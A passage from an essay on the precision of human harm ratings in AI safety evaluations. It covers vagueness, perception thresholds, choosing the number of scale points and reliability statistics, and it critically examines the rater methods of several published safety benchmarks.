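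The degree theorist Nicholas Smith accepts that no single degree of truth is correct. According to Williams (2011), in *Nicholas JJ Smith*, a review of Smith's 2008 book, Smith proposes that a language has many acceptable interpretations, each assigning exact degrees, and that nothing singles out one of them. Smith separates where boundaries lie from whether truth changes gradually or in jumps, which Fermüller (2010), in *Vagueness and Degrees of Truth*, calls the location problem and the jolt problem. Smith's theory deals with the location problem by allowing many interpretations and with the jolt problem by using degrees.

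Like supervaluationism, Smith's reply allows many acceptable assignments, but each of his assigns degrees of truth instead of plain truth and falsehood. On this view, harm scores could lie on a smooth 0-to-100 scale, but 62 would not be the uniquely correct score for any response. An evaluator could still use 62, just as a mapmaker has to draw a coastline somewhere. *Vagueness and mathematical precision* argues similarly that formal theories of language are models, and that some of their exactness is there only to make them easier to use.

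Weatherson also raises the possibility of dropping the numbers and keeping only comparisons, such as "this statement is at least as true as that one". For harm, this would mean ranking responses without scoring them. No one would then have to explain why a response scores 62 and not 61, but some pairs of responses may have no definite order.

### Degrees of truth and degrees of harm

The objection about Keefe's coat concerns degrees of truth, but a harm score is meant to be a degree of harm. It may be completely true that a mild insult is harmful, although its harm score should be low. *Vagueness and linguistics* makes the same distinction for height: whether someone is tall depends on their height, which is a definite fact even when "tall" is vague. Premise 1 is about the word "harmful", so it doesn't establish that amounts of harm are vague.

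Whether a harm has an exact score depends on what the scale measures. If a scale measured the money that victims of a scam lost, each scam could have an exact value, even if nobody knew it. Most harm scales ask for an overall judgement, which has no unit such as dollars. The instructions for *PluriHarms* gave one example for 0 and one for 100, and it is hard to see what would make 62 the right score for a response in between. Keefe's question about what could determine the number therefore applies to these scales too.

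Williams describes another view of partial truth, in which inconsistency is not a fault. If a statement is true to degree 0.7, perhaps an ideal judge would affirm it 70% of the time and deny it 30% of the time. A rater who did this would be judging perfectly but would repeat a yes/no label only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), compared with 50% for random guessing. Averaging many labels would then recover the degree, but a careless rater who gave the wrong label 30% of the time would produce the same data.

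### Differences too small to notice

In 1956, the psychologist R. Duncan Luce gave a precise account of how people judge items when they can't notice small differences. In what he called a semiorder, someone can rank two items only if they differ by more than a threshold. Suppose five responses have harm levels of 40, 44, 48, 52 and 56, and a rater notices only differences greater than 10. The rater can rank the response at 40 below those at 52 and 56, and the response at 44 below the one at 56, but can't rank any other pair.

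| Compared with | A (40) | B (44) | C (48) | D (52) | E (56) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | same | same | less harmful | less harmful |
| B | same | – | same | same | less harmful |
| C | same | same | – | same | same |
| D | more harmful | same | same | – | same |
| E | more harmful | more harmful | same | same | – |

(Each cell gives the rater's verdict on the response in the row.)

The rater can't tell neighbouring responses apart, but can tell that E is worse than A. Scores can't represent this by giving equal numbers to responses that seem the same, because if A equals B, B equals C, and so on, then A equals E. A scale with steps of 10 points would put A, B and C in one group and D and E in the next, separating C from D although they seem the same. Merging levels therefore can't remove every distinction that the rater is unable to make.

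Comparisons with a third response can also reveal an order between two that seem identical. In the table, the rater can distinguish D from A but not from B, which implies that B is more harmful than A.

They still don't determine exact levels. Levels of 40, 43, 49, 51 and 55 would produce the same table, and so would infinitely many others. Luce's model is compatible with exact degrees of harm that people perceive poorly, and also with there being no more to the responses' levels than the pattern of comparisons. (Real raters don't have a perfectly sharp threshold. They become gradually more likely to notice a difference as it grows.)

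### Harms with no single exchange rate

Suppose response P scores 8 for physical danger and 3 for humiliation, while response Q scores 5 and 7. If the two kinds of harm count equally, P averages 5.5 and Q averages 6, so Q is worse. If physical danger gets 70% of the weight, P scores 6.5 and Q scores 5.6. The order reverses when the weight on danger passes 57%.

If nothing makes 55% or 60% the correct weight, P and Q have no definite order. They aren't exactly equal either, because a slight increase in P's danger wouldn't clearly make it worse than Q. A third response that scores 9 for danger and 8 for humiliation is worse than both, whatever the weights. So some comparisons can be definite even when there is no exact overall score.

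This may help explain why participants in the study by Keswani and colleagues were less consistent when some facts favored one patient and some favored the other. Someone with no fixed exchange rate between years on a waiting list and years of life gained has to improvise one each time. But the participants may instead have had a fixed rate and applied it badly, and their choices don't show which explanation is right.

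An organisation can choose how much weight to give each kind of harm to suit its own purposes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that we judge ways of making a vague word precise by their simplicity, their usefulness and how well they preserve ordinary usage, not by whether they are true. A rater who gives physical danger a weight of 50% is filling a gap if the instructions don't specify a weight, but making a mistake if they set it at 60%.

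### When more than one rating is right

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when one person considers several ratings reasonable for the same item, in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. They say this can happen because the item lacks context, such as who is speaking to whom, or because the instructions don't fully define the property being rated. Raters usually have to choose a single answer anyway, but they could instead be allowed to select every answer that could reasonably apply, which the paper calls a response set.

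A forced choice hides how many raters found both answers reasonable. Suppose 50 of 100 raters consider only "toxic" reasonable, 20 consider only "not toxic" reasonable, and 30 accept both. If those 30 split evenly when forced to choose, the result is 65 votes for "toxic" and 35 for "not toxic". A second group, with 65 raters who accept only "toxic" and 35 who accept only "not toxic", would give the same result. But 80% of the first group would accept "toxic", compared with 65% of the second, so a filter that removes content when at least 70% of raters would accept "toxic" should remove it in the first case and keep it in the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices can't show which answers raters consider reasonable unless the instructions tell raters exactly what to do when several answers seem right.

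They then tested how this affects the choice of an AI judge, using 11 rating tasks and 9 commercial language models. Judges selected by their agreement with people's forced choices performed up to 31% worse than judges selected by response sets. In an earlier version of the experiments, Mistral Small ranked first of eight judges at rating toxicity when measured by response sets, but seventh when measured by forced choices.

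These results don't show how often people find more than one rating correct. The existing datasets contained only forced choices, so the researchers had to assume how many raters who gave one answer would also have accepted another, and they repeated the analysis with different assumptions. They did have response sets from the model judges, which varied widely. When a model judged a summary not fluent, the estimated chance that it would also have accepted "fluent" ranged from 10% to 53% across models.

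Guerdan and colleagues recommend instructions that cover items where both "yes" and "no" are reasonable, for example by adding a "maybe" option. If that isn't possible, they recommend collecting response sets for at least a small sample. In their experiments, 100 items with both kinds of rating were enough to recover most of the benefit.

Their framework doesn't cover continuous scales, but an evaluator could adapt the idea by asking raters for the lowest and highest scores they consider reasonable. Suppose a rater scores the same response 53 and later 66, and on both occasions considers anything from 50 to 70 reasonable. The change reflects an arbitrary choice within a stable range. If the range instead moves from 50–56 to 63–69, the rater has either made an error or changed their mind. Raters may also give a wide range because they lack information, so it helps to ask whether more information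 would narrow it.

### What consistency can establish

Even perfectly stable scores wouldn't prove that responses have exact degrees of harm. Raters might all learn to give 62 to any response that names a dangerous product without stating quantities. They would repeat that score reliably because the rule is easy to follow, and they would repeat 58 just as reliably if the rule assigned that score instead.

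Unstable scores don't prove that harm has no exact degree. People who estimate a table's length by eye give different answers on different days, but the table still has a definite length. If a rater's scores for the same item vary by 10 points, that variation limits how far an evaluator can trust a difference between two scores, whether or not harm has an exact degree.

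## Choosing the number of scale points

A harm scale needs enough points for raters to give different scores to responses they can tell apart. If it has more than that, raters have to choose arbitrarily between values that mean the same to them.

### What rounding costs

Suppose a rater's impression of a response is 63 on a scale from 0 to 100, but the form accepts only multiples of 10. The rater enters 60, which adds an error of 3 points. If impressions fall evenly between the available values, these rounding errors spread evenly from −*h*/2 to *h*/2, where *h* is the step from one value to the next. A spread of that shape has a variance of *h*²/12, so

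total error variance = (standard error)² + *h*²/12

A scale step as wide as the rater's standard error adds a twelfth, or 8%, to the error variance. A step twice as wide adds 33%, and a step half as wide adds 2%. The standard error rises by only 4%, 15% and 1%, because it is the square root of the variance.

The table applies this to a rater with a standard error of 10 points who scores responses with a true SD of 20.

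| Values on the scale | Step, in points out of 100 | Standard error with rounding | Strata |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 1 | 10.0 | 3.0 |
| 21 | 5 | 10.1 | 3.0 |
| 11 | 10 | 10.4 | 2.9 |
| 7 | 16.7 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 25 | 12.3 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 50 | 17.6 | 1.9 |

Replacing the 101-value slider with an 11-point scale loses almost none of this rater's precision, while going from five values to three loses a lot. A more careful rater, with a standard error of 3 points, would lose much more on the 11-point scale, because rounding to the nearest 10 would nearly double that rater's error variance and raise the standard error to 4.2. The right number of points therefore depends on how precise the rater is.

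A retest can underestimate the measurement error of a coarse scale. If the steps are much wider than the rater's own error, the rater tends to round a response the same way both times, so the rounding error cancels out of the difference between the two ratings. With steps ten times as wide as the rater's own error, the true standard error is 3.1 times that error, but a retest would estimate it at 2.4 times.

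Rounding errors mostly cancel in a panel mean, provided the raters' impressions of a response are spread over more than about one step of the scale. But if every rater's impression is close to 63 and the form accepts only multiples of 10, the mean will be 60 however many raters there are.

### How many levels people can identify

The best-known argument for scales of about seven points comes from Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*. Miller reviewed experiments in which people identified one stimulus at a time. In one, listeners assigned numbers to tones and heard the correct answer after each attempt. They never confused two or three different tones and rarely confused four, but they often made mistakes with five or more. However many tones there were, the listeners' answers carried no more information than perfect identification of about six. Across the senses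 and features Miller considered, the limit averaged about 6.5 categories, ranging from three for the curvature of a line to 15 for the position of a pointer between two marks.

In one of these experiments, which bears directly on sliders, observers judged where a pointer stood between two marks. In one version they could answer with any number from 0 to 100, and in the other they could use only the values the experimenter might show. They could tell apart nine to ten positions in both versions, so the additional numbers neither helped nor hurt.

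Seven points is probably too many for harm scores, because the listeners had correct answers to learn from and harm raters usually don't. Reliability can also be converted to bits for comparison with Miller's results. If scores are bell-shaped, they carry −½ log₂(1 − reliability) bits of information, and one bit is enough to tell two equally likely categories apart. Miller's average of 2.6 bits corresponds to a reliability of 0.97. The health-state ratings that Bijlenga and colleagues collected on a 0-to-100 line had a reliability of 0.69, or 0.8 bits, which is not enough to tell two such categories apart.

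Miller's limit of about seven categories applies to stimuli that vary in only one way. People could identify about 24 positions of a dot in a square, and about 150 tones that varied in six ways when they rated each of the six separately. Raters can likewise recognise many more than seven kinds of harmful response, but a single overall score has to place them all on one dimension.

Changing the range of the tones by a factor of about 20 barely changed how much information listeners conveyed, which implies that their errors grew with the range. If harm ratings behave the same way, a standard error from a pilot study whose items range from weather questions to trafficking will be too large for a workload of borderline medical answers. Matching the range of the pilot items to that of the real workload is therefore safer than assuming that the standard error carries over.

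### Test–retest consistency from 2 to 101 points

In *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, Preston and Colman (2000) asked 149 people, most of them students, to rate a shop or restaurant they had visited. Each person rated the same five aspects of the service on 11 scales, in random order. One to three weeks later, 129 of them repeated all the ratings.

| Points on the scale | Test–retest reliability |
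|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.91 |
| 6 | 0.92 |
| 7 | 0.93 |
| 8 | 0.94 |
| 9 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.93 |
| 11 | 0.92 |
| 101 | 0.90 |

The 2-, 3-, 4- and 101-point scales were significantly less reliable than the 8- and 9-point scales. The scales with 5 to 11 points did not differ significantly from one another. Error made up 6% of the variation on the best scales, 10% on the 101-point scale and 14% on the 3-point scale.

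The drop at 101 points fits the worry about arbitrary choices, but it may have another cause, since respondents circled a printed number on the shorter scales and wrote one down on the longest. All the figures may also be too high, because people who answer the same question 11 times in one sitting can base each answer on the previous ones. Since each respondent chose which shop or restaurant to rate, the figures measure how well the ratings separated respondents with different experiences, not how finely one person could rank several restaurants.

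When asked how adequately each scale let them express their feelings, respondents gave the 101-point scale an average of 79 out of 100, the highest score, and the two-point scale 18. They also rated the 101-point scale the slowest and hardest to use. Raters who ask for a finer scale may well feel that they need one, but that is weak evidence that they would use it consistently.

Other research on scale length is inconsistent. Preston and Colman describe a simulation in which agreement between raters improved up to seven points and then hardly changed up to 100. They also describe an experiment in which scales from 2 to 19 points were equally reliable. *Literature review to assemble the evidence for response scales* (Gries, Berry and colleagues, 2018) examined 186 texts on questionnaires for patients and found no consensus on the best type of scale, although verbal scales with five or six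 points were more informative than shorter ones. The evidence against scales with two to four points is therefore fairly good, but there is much less evidence for preferring any particular number above five.

### Clustering on round numbers

People often ignore most of the values on a long scale. For *What Is the Maximum Number of Levels Needed in Pain Intensity Measurement?*, Jensen, Turner and Romano (1994) asked 124 patients with chronic pain to rate their least, worst, current and average pain from 0 to 100, before and after treatment. Almost all answered in multiples of 5 or 10, and many used only multiples of 10.

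The researchers then rounded the answers to simulate shorter scales. Measures Registry's *Numerical Rating Scale (NRS)*, a summary of the study, reports that the 11- and 21-point versions correlated with the original scores at 0.99 or higher, and that versions with six or fewer points did worse. Rounding therefore loses little, but this doesn't show that patients can distinguish 11 levels of pain, because rounding any smooth set of scores with a standard deviation of 20 to the nearest 10 gives a correlation of about 0.99. The patients also never used the shorter scales and might have answered differently if they had.

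To test whether a rater favors round numbers, an evaluator can count how many of the rater's scores are multiples of 5. It is best to leave out scores of 0 and 100, which raters may choose because they are the ends of the scale. Of the 99 values in between, 19 are multiples of 5, so a rater with no preference for round numbers would choose about 8 of them in a set of 40 scores. Thirteen or more would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. This test assumes that the scores are spread fairly smoothly. If they bunch in one region, it is better to compare the number of scores at 60, for example, with the average number at 58, 59, 61 and 62. The evaluator should test each rater separately, because a few people who round everything can create spikes in the combined data.

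A rater whose scores are typically off by 10 points loses little by rounding to the nearest 10, so clustering at multiples of 10 isn't necessarily a fault. The standard error from a retest already includes most of the rounding error, which doesn't need to be added separately.

When scores cluster, a small change in a cut-off can affect many responses. Suppose 8% of all responses score exactly 70 and hardly any score 69 or 71. A rule that blocks responses scoring 70 or above will block the whole cluster, but raising the cut-off to 71 will let it through.

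Hiding the number on a slider would probably remove most of the clustering, since raters couldn't aim for a round number such as 70. The scores would look smoother, but the raters' judgements would be no more fine-grained.

### The case for finer scales

*Psychometric benefits of self-chosen rating scales over given rating scales* (Kutscher and Eid, 2024) provides some of the better evidence for longer scales. Kutscher and Eid randomly assigned about 7,000 online workers to answer eight questions about their well-being on a scale with 4, 6 or 11 points. Later in the same survey, the workers answered the questions again on whichever of the three scales they preferred.

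| Points on the scale | Reliability, assigned scale | Reliability, self-chosen scale |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| 11 | 0.72 | 0.82 |

Reliability rose with the number of points in both conditions. The usual objection is that personal response styles, such as favouring the ends of a scale or keeping to a narrow part of it, can inflate such figures. Someone who ticks the top box for every question looks very consistent, but partly out of habit. Kutscher, Crayen and Eid (2017), in *Using a Mixed IRT Model to Assess the Scale Usage*, cite research in which such habits accounted for up to 25% of the variability in scores. Harm raters can have the same habits, and a retest would not reveal them because they would affect both sets of ratings.

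This reply has less force against the figures in the table, because Kutscher and Eid calculated them with a statistical model that separates response styles from well-being. Without that adjustment, reliability was between 0.90 and 0.93 on every scale. Response styles therefore can't explain the gain from longer scales, unless the model missed some of them.

People who chose the 11-point scale may already have been better at making fine distinctions, which is a better reason for caution. When people were randomly assigned a scale, which removes this problem, the gain was much smaller, from 0.67 to 0.72, or from 2.2 levels to 2.5 by the strata formula. These figures also measure how consistently people answered eight related questions in one sitting, not whether they would give the same answers two weeks later.

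### Larger numbers for the same judgement

Li and colleagues compared three scales on texts much closer to those in AI evaluations. Twelve graduate students scored the same 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, in sessions about a week or more apart. The items came in equal numbers from six benchmarks, including one on toxic language and one on moral choices.

| Scale | Reliability of the 12-person mean | Implied reliability of one person | Strata for one person |
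|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.957 | 0.65 | 2.2 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.941 | 0.57 | 1.9 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.953 | 0.63 | 2.1 |

The published figures are absolute-agreement intraclass correlations for the average of all 12 students' scores. Averaging 12 scores divides the error variance by 12, and reversing that step gives the estimates for one student. On each scale, a single score from one of these students could distinguish only about two levels. Even that may be too many for any one task, because the 150 items come from six benchmarks.

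The experiment compared scales with different ranges, and larger numbers brought no gain. It did not test how many steps raters need, because the instructions allowed fractions on every scale. Someone using the 0-to-5 scale could enter 3.7, and with one decimal place that scale has 51 values.

The lower figure for the 0-to-10 scale is weak evidence against ten-point scales. The dip came almost entirely from the six men, whose panel reliability was 0.904, 0.836 and 0.898 on the three scales. For the six women it was 0.933, 0.932 and 0.920. With so few people, one or two could have caused the dip. On the 25 toxic-language items, the full panel's reliability was 0.953, 0.932 and 0.942, so the 0-to-100 scale again showed no benefit.

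All these figures count differences of opinion as error, so they don't measure test–retest consistency. Each person scored every item three times, so converting the scores to a common range and comparing them across sessions would give an estimate of each person's consistency. Li and colleagues made that comparison for AI judges but not for people.

### Labels and example responses

A number means little to a rater without a description, and describing every level gives raters a common standard to return to on a second occasion. Kutscher and Eid, whose own scales had labels only at the ends, cite evidence that labelling every point reduces response bias. Writing the labels also helps test how many points a harm scale can support, because if the evaluator can't write a description that separates two neighbouring values, raters will probably struggle to separate them too. For example, raters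 have no real way to decide between 7 and 8 if the labels are "could cause serious injury" and "could cause very serious injury". They can look for the difference between "gives general information about a dangerous method" and "gives enough detail to carry it out".

A slider has too many values to label, so example responses are more practical. Gries and colleagues also advise against putting words or numbers along the line, because these can bias where people put their mark. Besides examples for the two ends, like those in *PluriHarms*, the instructions could include examples for 25, 50 and 75, using responses with panel means close to those values. But raters may copy an example's score for anything that resembles it, which creates new clusters. And if the example at 75 concerns weapons, raters still have to work out how a cruel insult compares. The simplest way to test whether examples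 help is to give them to a random half of the raters in the pilot and compare the two groups' standard errors.

A harm scale should have a separate box for "not sure" so that raters don't use the midpoint to record uncertainty. A rater may be unsure whether a response is harmless or catastrophic, and recording that as 5 out of 10 would wrongly indicate moderate harm.

### Values that raters skip

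Rasch models and related models can show whether raters treat every value as a distinct step. The models estimate a threshold for each pair of neighbouring values, the point where a rater is equally likely to choose either. On a scale that works as intended, the thresholds rise in order. If the threshold between 7 and 8 falls below the one between 6 and 7, then 7 is never the most likely rating at any level of harm. Researchers call such thresholds disordered.

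In the experiment by Kutscher and Eid, disordered thresholds became more common as the assigned scales grew longer. Among the respondents who favoured the extremes most strongly, 17% of thresholds were disordered on the four-point scale, 48% on the six-point scale and 63% on the 11-point scale. Among respondents who chose the 11-point scale themselves, even the most orderly distinguished only about seven of its values. In a study by Kutscher and colleagues, 7,036 Australian employees rated their job satisfaction from 0 to 10. The largest group, 40% of the sample, distinguished at most six values, and everyone else distinguished fewer.

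A skipped value can still carry some information. Responses that receive a 7 may be more harmful on average than those that receive a 6, even if 7 is never the most likely score. The evaluator should therefore check the average harm level of the responses at each value as well as the thresholds.

Merging neighbouring values often leaves reliability unchanged. Schutte, Wissing and colleagues (2016), in *Rasch analysis of the Meaning in Life Questionnaire*, studied 601 adults who had answered questions about meaning in life on a seven-point scale. The thresholds were disordered for the questions about searching for meaning. When the researchers merged some of the values to leave five or six, reliability stayed at 0.86. They followed published guidelines under which a merger should make intuitive sense, leave at least ten answers at each value, and put the thresholds in order.

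The guideline about ten answers needs care when applied to harm scores. The top value may be rare because catastrophic responses are rare, and merging it with the value below would erase the most important distinction on the scale. It is better to add more severe items to the pilot.

### Choosing a scale from a pilot

An evaluator can use a pilot study to choose a scale as follows:

1. Have raters score the pilot items twice on a scale from 0 to 100, so that coarse steps don't hide part of the error. Calculate the standard error in the region where the scores will affect decisions.
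2. Make each step about as wide as that standard error. The number of values is then roughly 100 divided by the standard error, plus one. A standard error of 20 points calls for 6 values, and one of 5 points calls for 21.
3. If every value needs a written description, allow steps up to twice as wide as the standard error, which adds at most 33% to the error variance.
4. Try the new scale on fresh items, and merge values that raters don't treat as distinct.

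If raters differ in consistency, it is better to suit the scale to the more consistent ones. A scale that is slightly too fine causes the others few problems, and evaluators can round scores later, but they can't recover distinctions that raters had no way to record. For the same reason, they should round results only when reporting them, after any averaging.

If the standard error is 11 points, roughly what the health-state ratings would imply, the rule gives about ten values. A scale from 0 to 10 is then a convenient choice. It adds 7% to the error variance, compared with 19% for a seven-point scale and 43% for a five-point scale. Its 11 values are not 11 distinguishable levels of harm, because two single scores would still have to differ by four points on the 0–10 scale to pass the 95% test.

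## Checking AI safety evaluations that use human raters

Published harm scores rarely come with a retest, so readers have to judge their precision from other details. Five questions cover most of what matters:

1. What did people score? A score for a prompt describes a request, while a score for a response describes what a model did with it.
2. How many people scored each item? A dataset can contain thousands of ratings but only two or three for each item.
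3. How many values did the scale have, and which end meant harmful?
4. Did anyone score the same item twice?
5. Does the conclusion rest on single scores, panel means or averages over many items?

The last question matters most, because these three kinds of result have very different errors. If *J* raters each score all *I* of an AI system's responses, the error variance of the system's average score is roughly

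rater variance / *J* + item variance / *I* + residual variance / (*I* × *J*)

The first term comes from differences in raters' severity, the second from the choice of items, and the third from everything else, including occasion noise. Adding items shrinks the second and third terms but not the first. An average over thousands of responses can therefore contain almost no occasion noise and still depend heavily on who rated them.

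The table applies the questions to five evaluations, two of which need introducing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give partial, safe answers instead of simply complying or refusing. *Nuanced Safety in Generative AI* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025), earlier titled *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, tests whether raters' scores follow the severity of the content they rate.

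| Evaluation | Items | Raters per item | Scale | Repeats reported | Main results rest on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PluriHarms* | 150 prompts | 100 | 0 to 100 | None | Panel means and predictions of single scores |
| Yuan and colleagues | Responses to 2,000 prompts | 3 to 5 | 0 to 3 (3 is safest) | None | Averages over many responses |
| *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* | 5,808 responses | About 16, then 12 | 1 to 5 | None | Totals over many responses |
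| *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* | 360 responses | 3 | 1 to 5 | None | Agreement between single scores |
| Mishra and colleagues | Prompts paired with images | Groups of crowd raters, plus 5 experts | 0 to 4; experts yes/no | None | The most common score in each group |

### Repeats that are not retests

Safety datasets with a true retest, in which the same person rates the same item twice, are hard to find, and a few from 2025 and 2026 only appear to have one. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), different people rated the 225 "duplicate prompts" on a four-point harm scale. Across 945 pairs of annotators, kappa was 0.55 after the four points were reduced to two. This measures agreement between raters on a deliberately difficult set of prompts.

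Other papers collect fine-grained scores but check agreement only on coarser ones. *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) had annotators score responses on a ten-point rubric but reports agreement only as kappa for yes/no labels. If the cut-off is below 7, a 7 from one rater and a 10 from another count as agreement. Such a kappa may support the yes/no result, but it can't show whether differences between scores on the ten-point scale are meaningful.

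Raters can also agree on most items and still report very different harm rates. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two annotators checked the same 1,050 pairs of prompts and responses. One marked 161 as harmful (15.3%) and the other marked 103 (9.8%). Yet an agreement statistic covering both annotators and an AI judge was 0.87, because they agreed on most of the many harmless pairs. If a developer had used the first annotator last year and the second this year, the harm rate would have appeared to fall by about a third with no change in the model.

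### Prompts scored by 100 people

For *PluriHarms*, participants in the United States scored every prompt once, in random order and in whole numbers. They imagined that an AI assistant had given a helpful and accurate answer, so the scores measure the danger of complying with a request, not of any text a model wrote.

The panel means are precise. Even if half the participants scored a prompt 0 and half scored it 100, the standard error of its mean would be only about 5 points. With a more typical standard deviation of 25, a difference of about 7 points between two prompts' means would pass the 95% test, and a smaller difference would probably be enough because the same people scored both prompts.

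The study used an AI model to write versions of each request at 11 intended levels of harm, and the intended levels correlated at 0.59 with people's ratings. Random error in the mean ratings is too small to have lowered that correlation much, so the model's standard for harm probably differed from the raters' average view.

Predictions of one person's scores are harder to assess. The researchers gave language models 100 prompts with a participant's own scores and asked them to predict that participant's scores for the other 50. GPT-5 did best, with an average error of 19.5 points. When the examples used the panel's mean scores instead, the average error was 25.6 points. The improvement shows that participants differed from one another in ways that lasted at least through the session, since pure noise in the examples wouldn't help predict the other scores.

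The paper concludes that these predictions could improve considerably, but nobody can tell how much without repeat ratings. Even a model that predicted a participant's lasting value for every prompt exactly would miss their actual ratings by the size of their random error. If that error is bell-shaped with a standard error of 11 points, the figure suggested by the health-state ratings, the average miss can't fall below about 9 points. If the standard error is 20 points, the minimum is 16, and GPT-5's average miss was already close to that. The published results are compatible with any standard error up to about 24 points.

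The paper's data also can't show how much of the disagreement among raters is noise, though the paper is right that not all of it is. Prompt features and rater traits together explain about 31% of the variation in scores. The rest combines differences between prompts that the features miss, personal views unrelated to the measured traits, and occasion noise.

The appendix describes other checks. Three attention checks told participants to give a score within a stated range, and the researchers excluded 8 of 108 people for failing at least one. Participants also scored three plainly harmful prompts, such as one about a car bomb, which averaged 92.0, and three plainly harmless ones, such as one about a CV, which averaged 6.6. The researchers treat this gap as support for the ratings' reliability. It shows that participants were paying attention and using the scale in the right direction, but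 it is little evidence of consistency in the middle three of the 11 levels, where the researchers aimed to place 64% of their 150 prompts.

### An interval with no possible score inside it

Yuan and colleagues had reviewers compare responses from GPT-5 Thinking and o3, an earlier OpenAI model. The reviewers saw a prompt about illicit behaviour with both responses side by side, without the models' names, and scored each for safety.

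| Model | Average safety | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.4611 | 0.0113 | 2.4389–2.4833 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 2.5888 | 0.0095 | 2.5701–2.6075 |

The interval from 2.4389 to 2.4833 describes where the average score would probably fall if the researchers repeated the exercise with similar prompts and ratings. It doesn't describe individual scores, which could only be 0, 1, 2 or 3. The interval is narrow because there were thousands of ratings, and it would be almost as narrow if individual reviewers were quite inconsistent. A reviewer who gave a response a 2 might easily give the same response a 3 the next week.

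The interval may still be somewhat too narrow. The share of ratings on the safe side (85% for o3) suggests that single scores had a standard deviation of about 0.9. A standard error of 0.0113 then corresponds to roughly 6,000 independent ratings, or three for each prompt, so the calculation appears to treat every rating as independent. But ratings of the same response are correlated, since a dangerous answer tends to get low scores from everyone.

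The comparison between the models holds despite this problem. The difference of 0.1277 is 8.7 times its standard error. In the worst case, all five reviewers would always give a response the same score, so five ratings would carry no more information than one. The standard errors would then be 2.2 times as large, but the difference would still be 3.9 times its standard error. The test also ignores the fact that both models answered the same prompts for the same reviewers, so it probably overstates the standard error.

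The absolute level of 2.46 is less certain. The paper doesn't state how many reviewers took part. If there were 30, and their severity had a standard deviation of 0.3 points, differences in severity alone would give the average a standard error of 0.055, about five times the published one. A different group of 30 could easily have produced 2.37 or 2.55. This uncertainty has little effect on the comparison between the two models, but it matters a lot when comparing 2.46 with an average from another study or a fixed target such as 2.5.

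A bias shared by all the reviewers would leave the interval unchanged. The reviewers used their own judgement without seeing OpenAI's safety policy, so they could have missed technical details that make an answer dangerous. The comparison would still be fair if they missed such details equally often in both models' responses, but it would favour GPT-5 Thinking if they missed them more often in cautious partial answers than in full instructions.

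The four decimal places are unnecessary, since the standard error already affects the second, but they are harmless because the interval is also published. Two other results don't depend on treating the scale's steps as equal. The share judged safe rose from 85% for o3 to 90% for GPT-5 Thinking, and the share scored 0 fell by half. The evidence is strong for a claim about which model reviewers found safer on average, and the lack of repeat ratings hardly matters for that claim.

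### A change of models and a change of raters

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* used the same 726 adversarial prompts twice, first on four models and later on their successors. Seventeen people rated the first set of responses and 12 rated the second. The appendix reports a statistical model with 29 participants, so apparently nobody rated both sets.

The paper measures harm mainly by attack success rate, which in practice is close to the share of ratings of 2 or higher. By this measure, GPT and Claude models became worse, while Pixtral and Qwen models improved. (The main text and the appendix disagree about the first phase. For GPT-4o with text-only prompts, one gives 4.3% and the other 30%. The published counts of ratings fit the appendix much better.)

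Those counts also make it possible to try stricter cut-offs.

| Model family | Rated 2 or higher | Rated 3 or higher | Rated 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, then GPT-5 | 19%, then 27% | 15%, then 13% | 9%, then 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, then 4.5 | 11%, then 19% | 6%, then 8% | 3%, then 4% |
| Pixtral 12B, then Large | 62%, then 55% | 53%, then 43% | 38%, then 29% |
| Qwen VL Plus, then Omni | 39%, then 34% | 31%, then 27% | 20%, then 18% |

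GPT-5 appears worse than GPT-4o only at the lowest cut-off. Ratings of "mildly harmful" rose from 4% to 14%, while ratings of "extremely harmful" fell from 5% to 1%. The average rating barely changed, from 1.49 to 1.46. Whether GPT-5 is worse depends on whether a rating of 2, which the scale defines as minor and negligible, counts as a successful attack. The Claude models got worse at all three cut-offs, though most of their increase was also in mild ratings.

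The new panel could have caused some of this increase. If the second panel was more likely to give a 2 where the first gave a 1, models with many nearly harmless responses would look worse, while models with many obviously harmful ones would hardly change. A change in the mix of items could have had a similar effect. Ratings of 5 fell from 10.6% of the total in the first phase to 6.3% in the second, and raters can judge mild responses more harshly when they see fewer extreme ones.

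The models also changed. Annotators flagged 63% of the ratings for GPT-4o as default refusals, where the model simply declined to answer, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5. Raters have almost no reason to give a blunt refusal anything but a 1, but they have more room to give a 2 to the partial answers that OpenAI trained GPT-5 to write. The increase in mild ratings could therefore come from the new training, a change in raters' standards, or both.

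The paper's main statistical model partly accounts for the change of panel by estimating a separate severity for each annotator. The standard error for the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-4o is 0.24 on the model's log-odds scale, compared with 0.06 for the difference between Pixtral 12B and GPT-4o, which the same people rated. These figures are approximate because the fitting procedure didn't fully converge, but the larger one properly reflects the uncertainty added by new raters. However, the adjustment assumes that both panels are random samples from the same population, and that a severe rater is equally severe at every step of the scale. It wouldn't correct for a change in how raters were trained, or for a panel that differed only in how it used the number 2.

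The researchers could separate these explanations by asking the second panel to rate a few hundred responses from the first phase. If the new raters gave them the same scores as the first panel did, the change must come from the models. Inviting some of the original raters back would also work, and would supply the missing test–retest data.

### One set of ratings, two verdicts on reliability

The appendix to *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* reports three measures of agreement for each model.

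| Model | Exact agreement | Krippendorff's alpha | Gwet's AC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79% | 0.936 | 0.948 |
| Qwen Omni | 67% | 0.912 | 0.866 |
| Qwen VL Plus | 60% | 0.862 | 0.840 |
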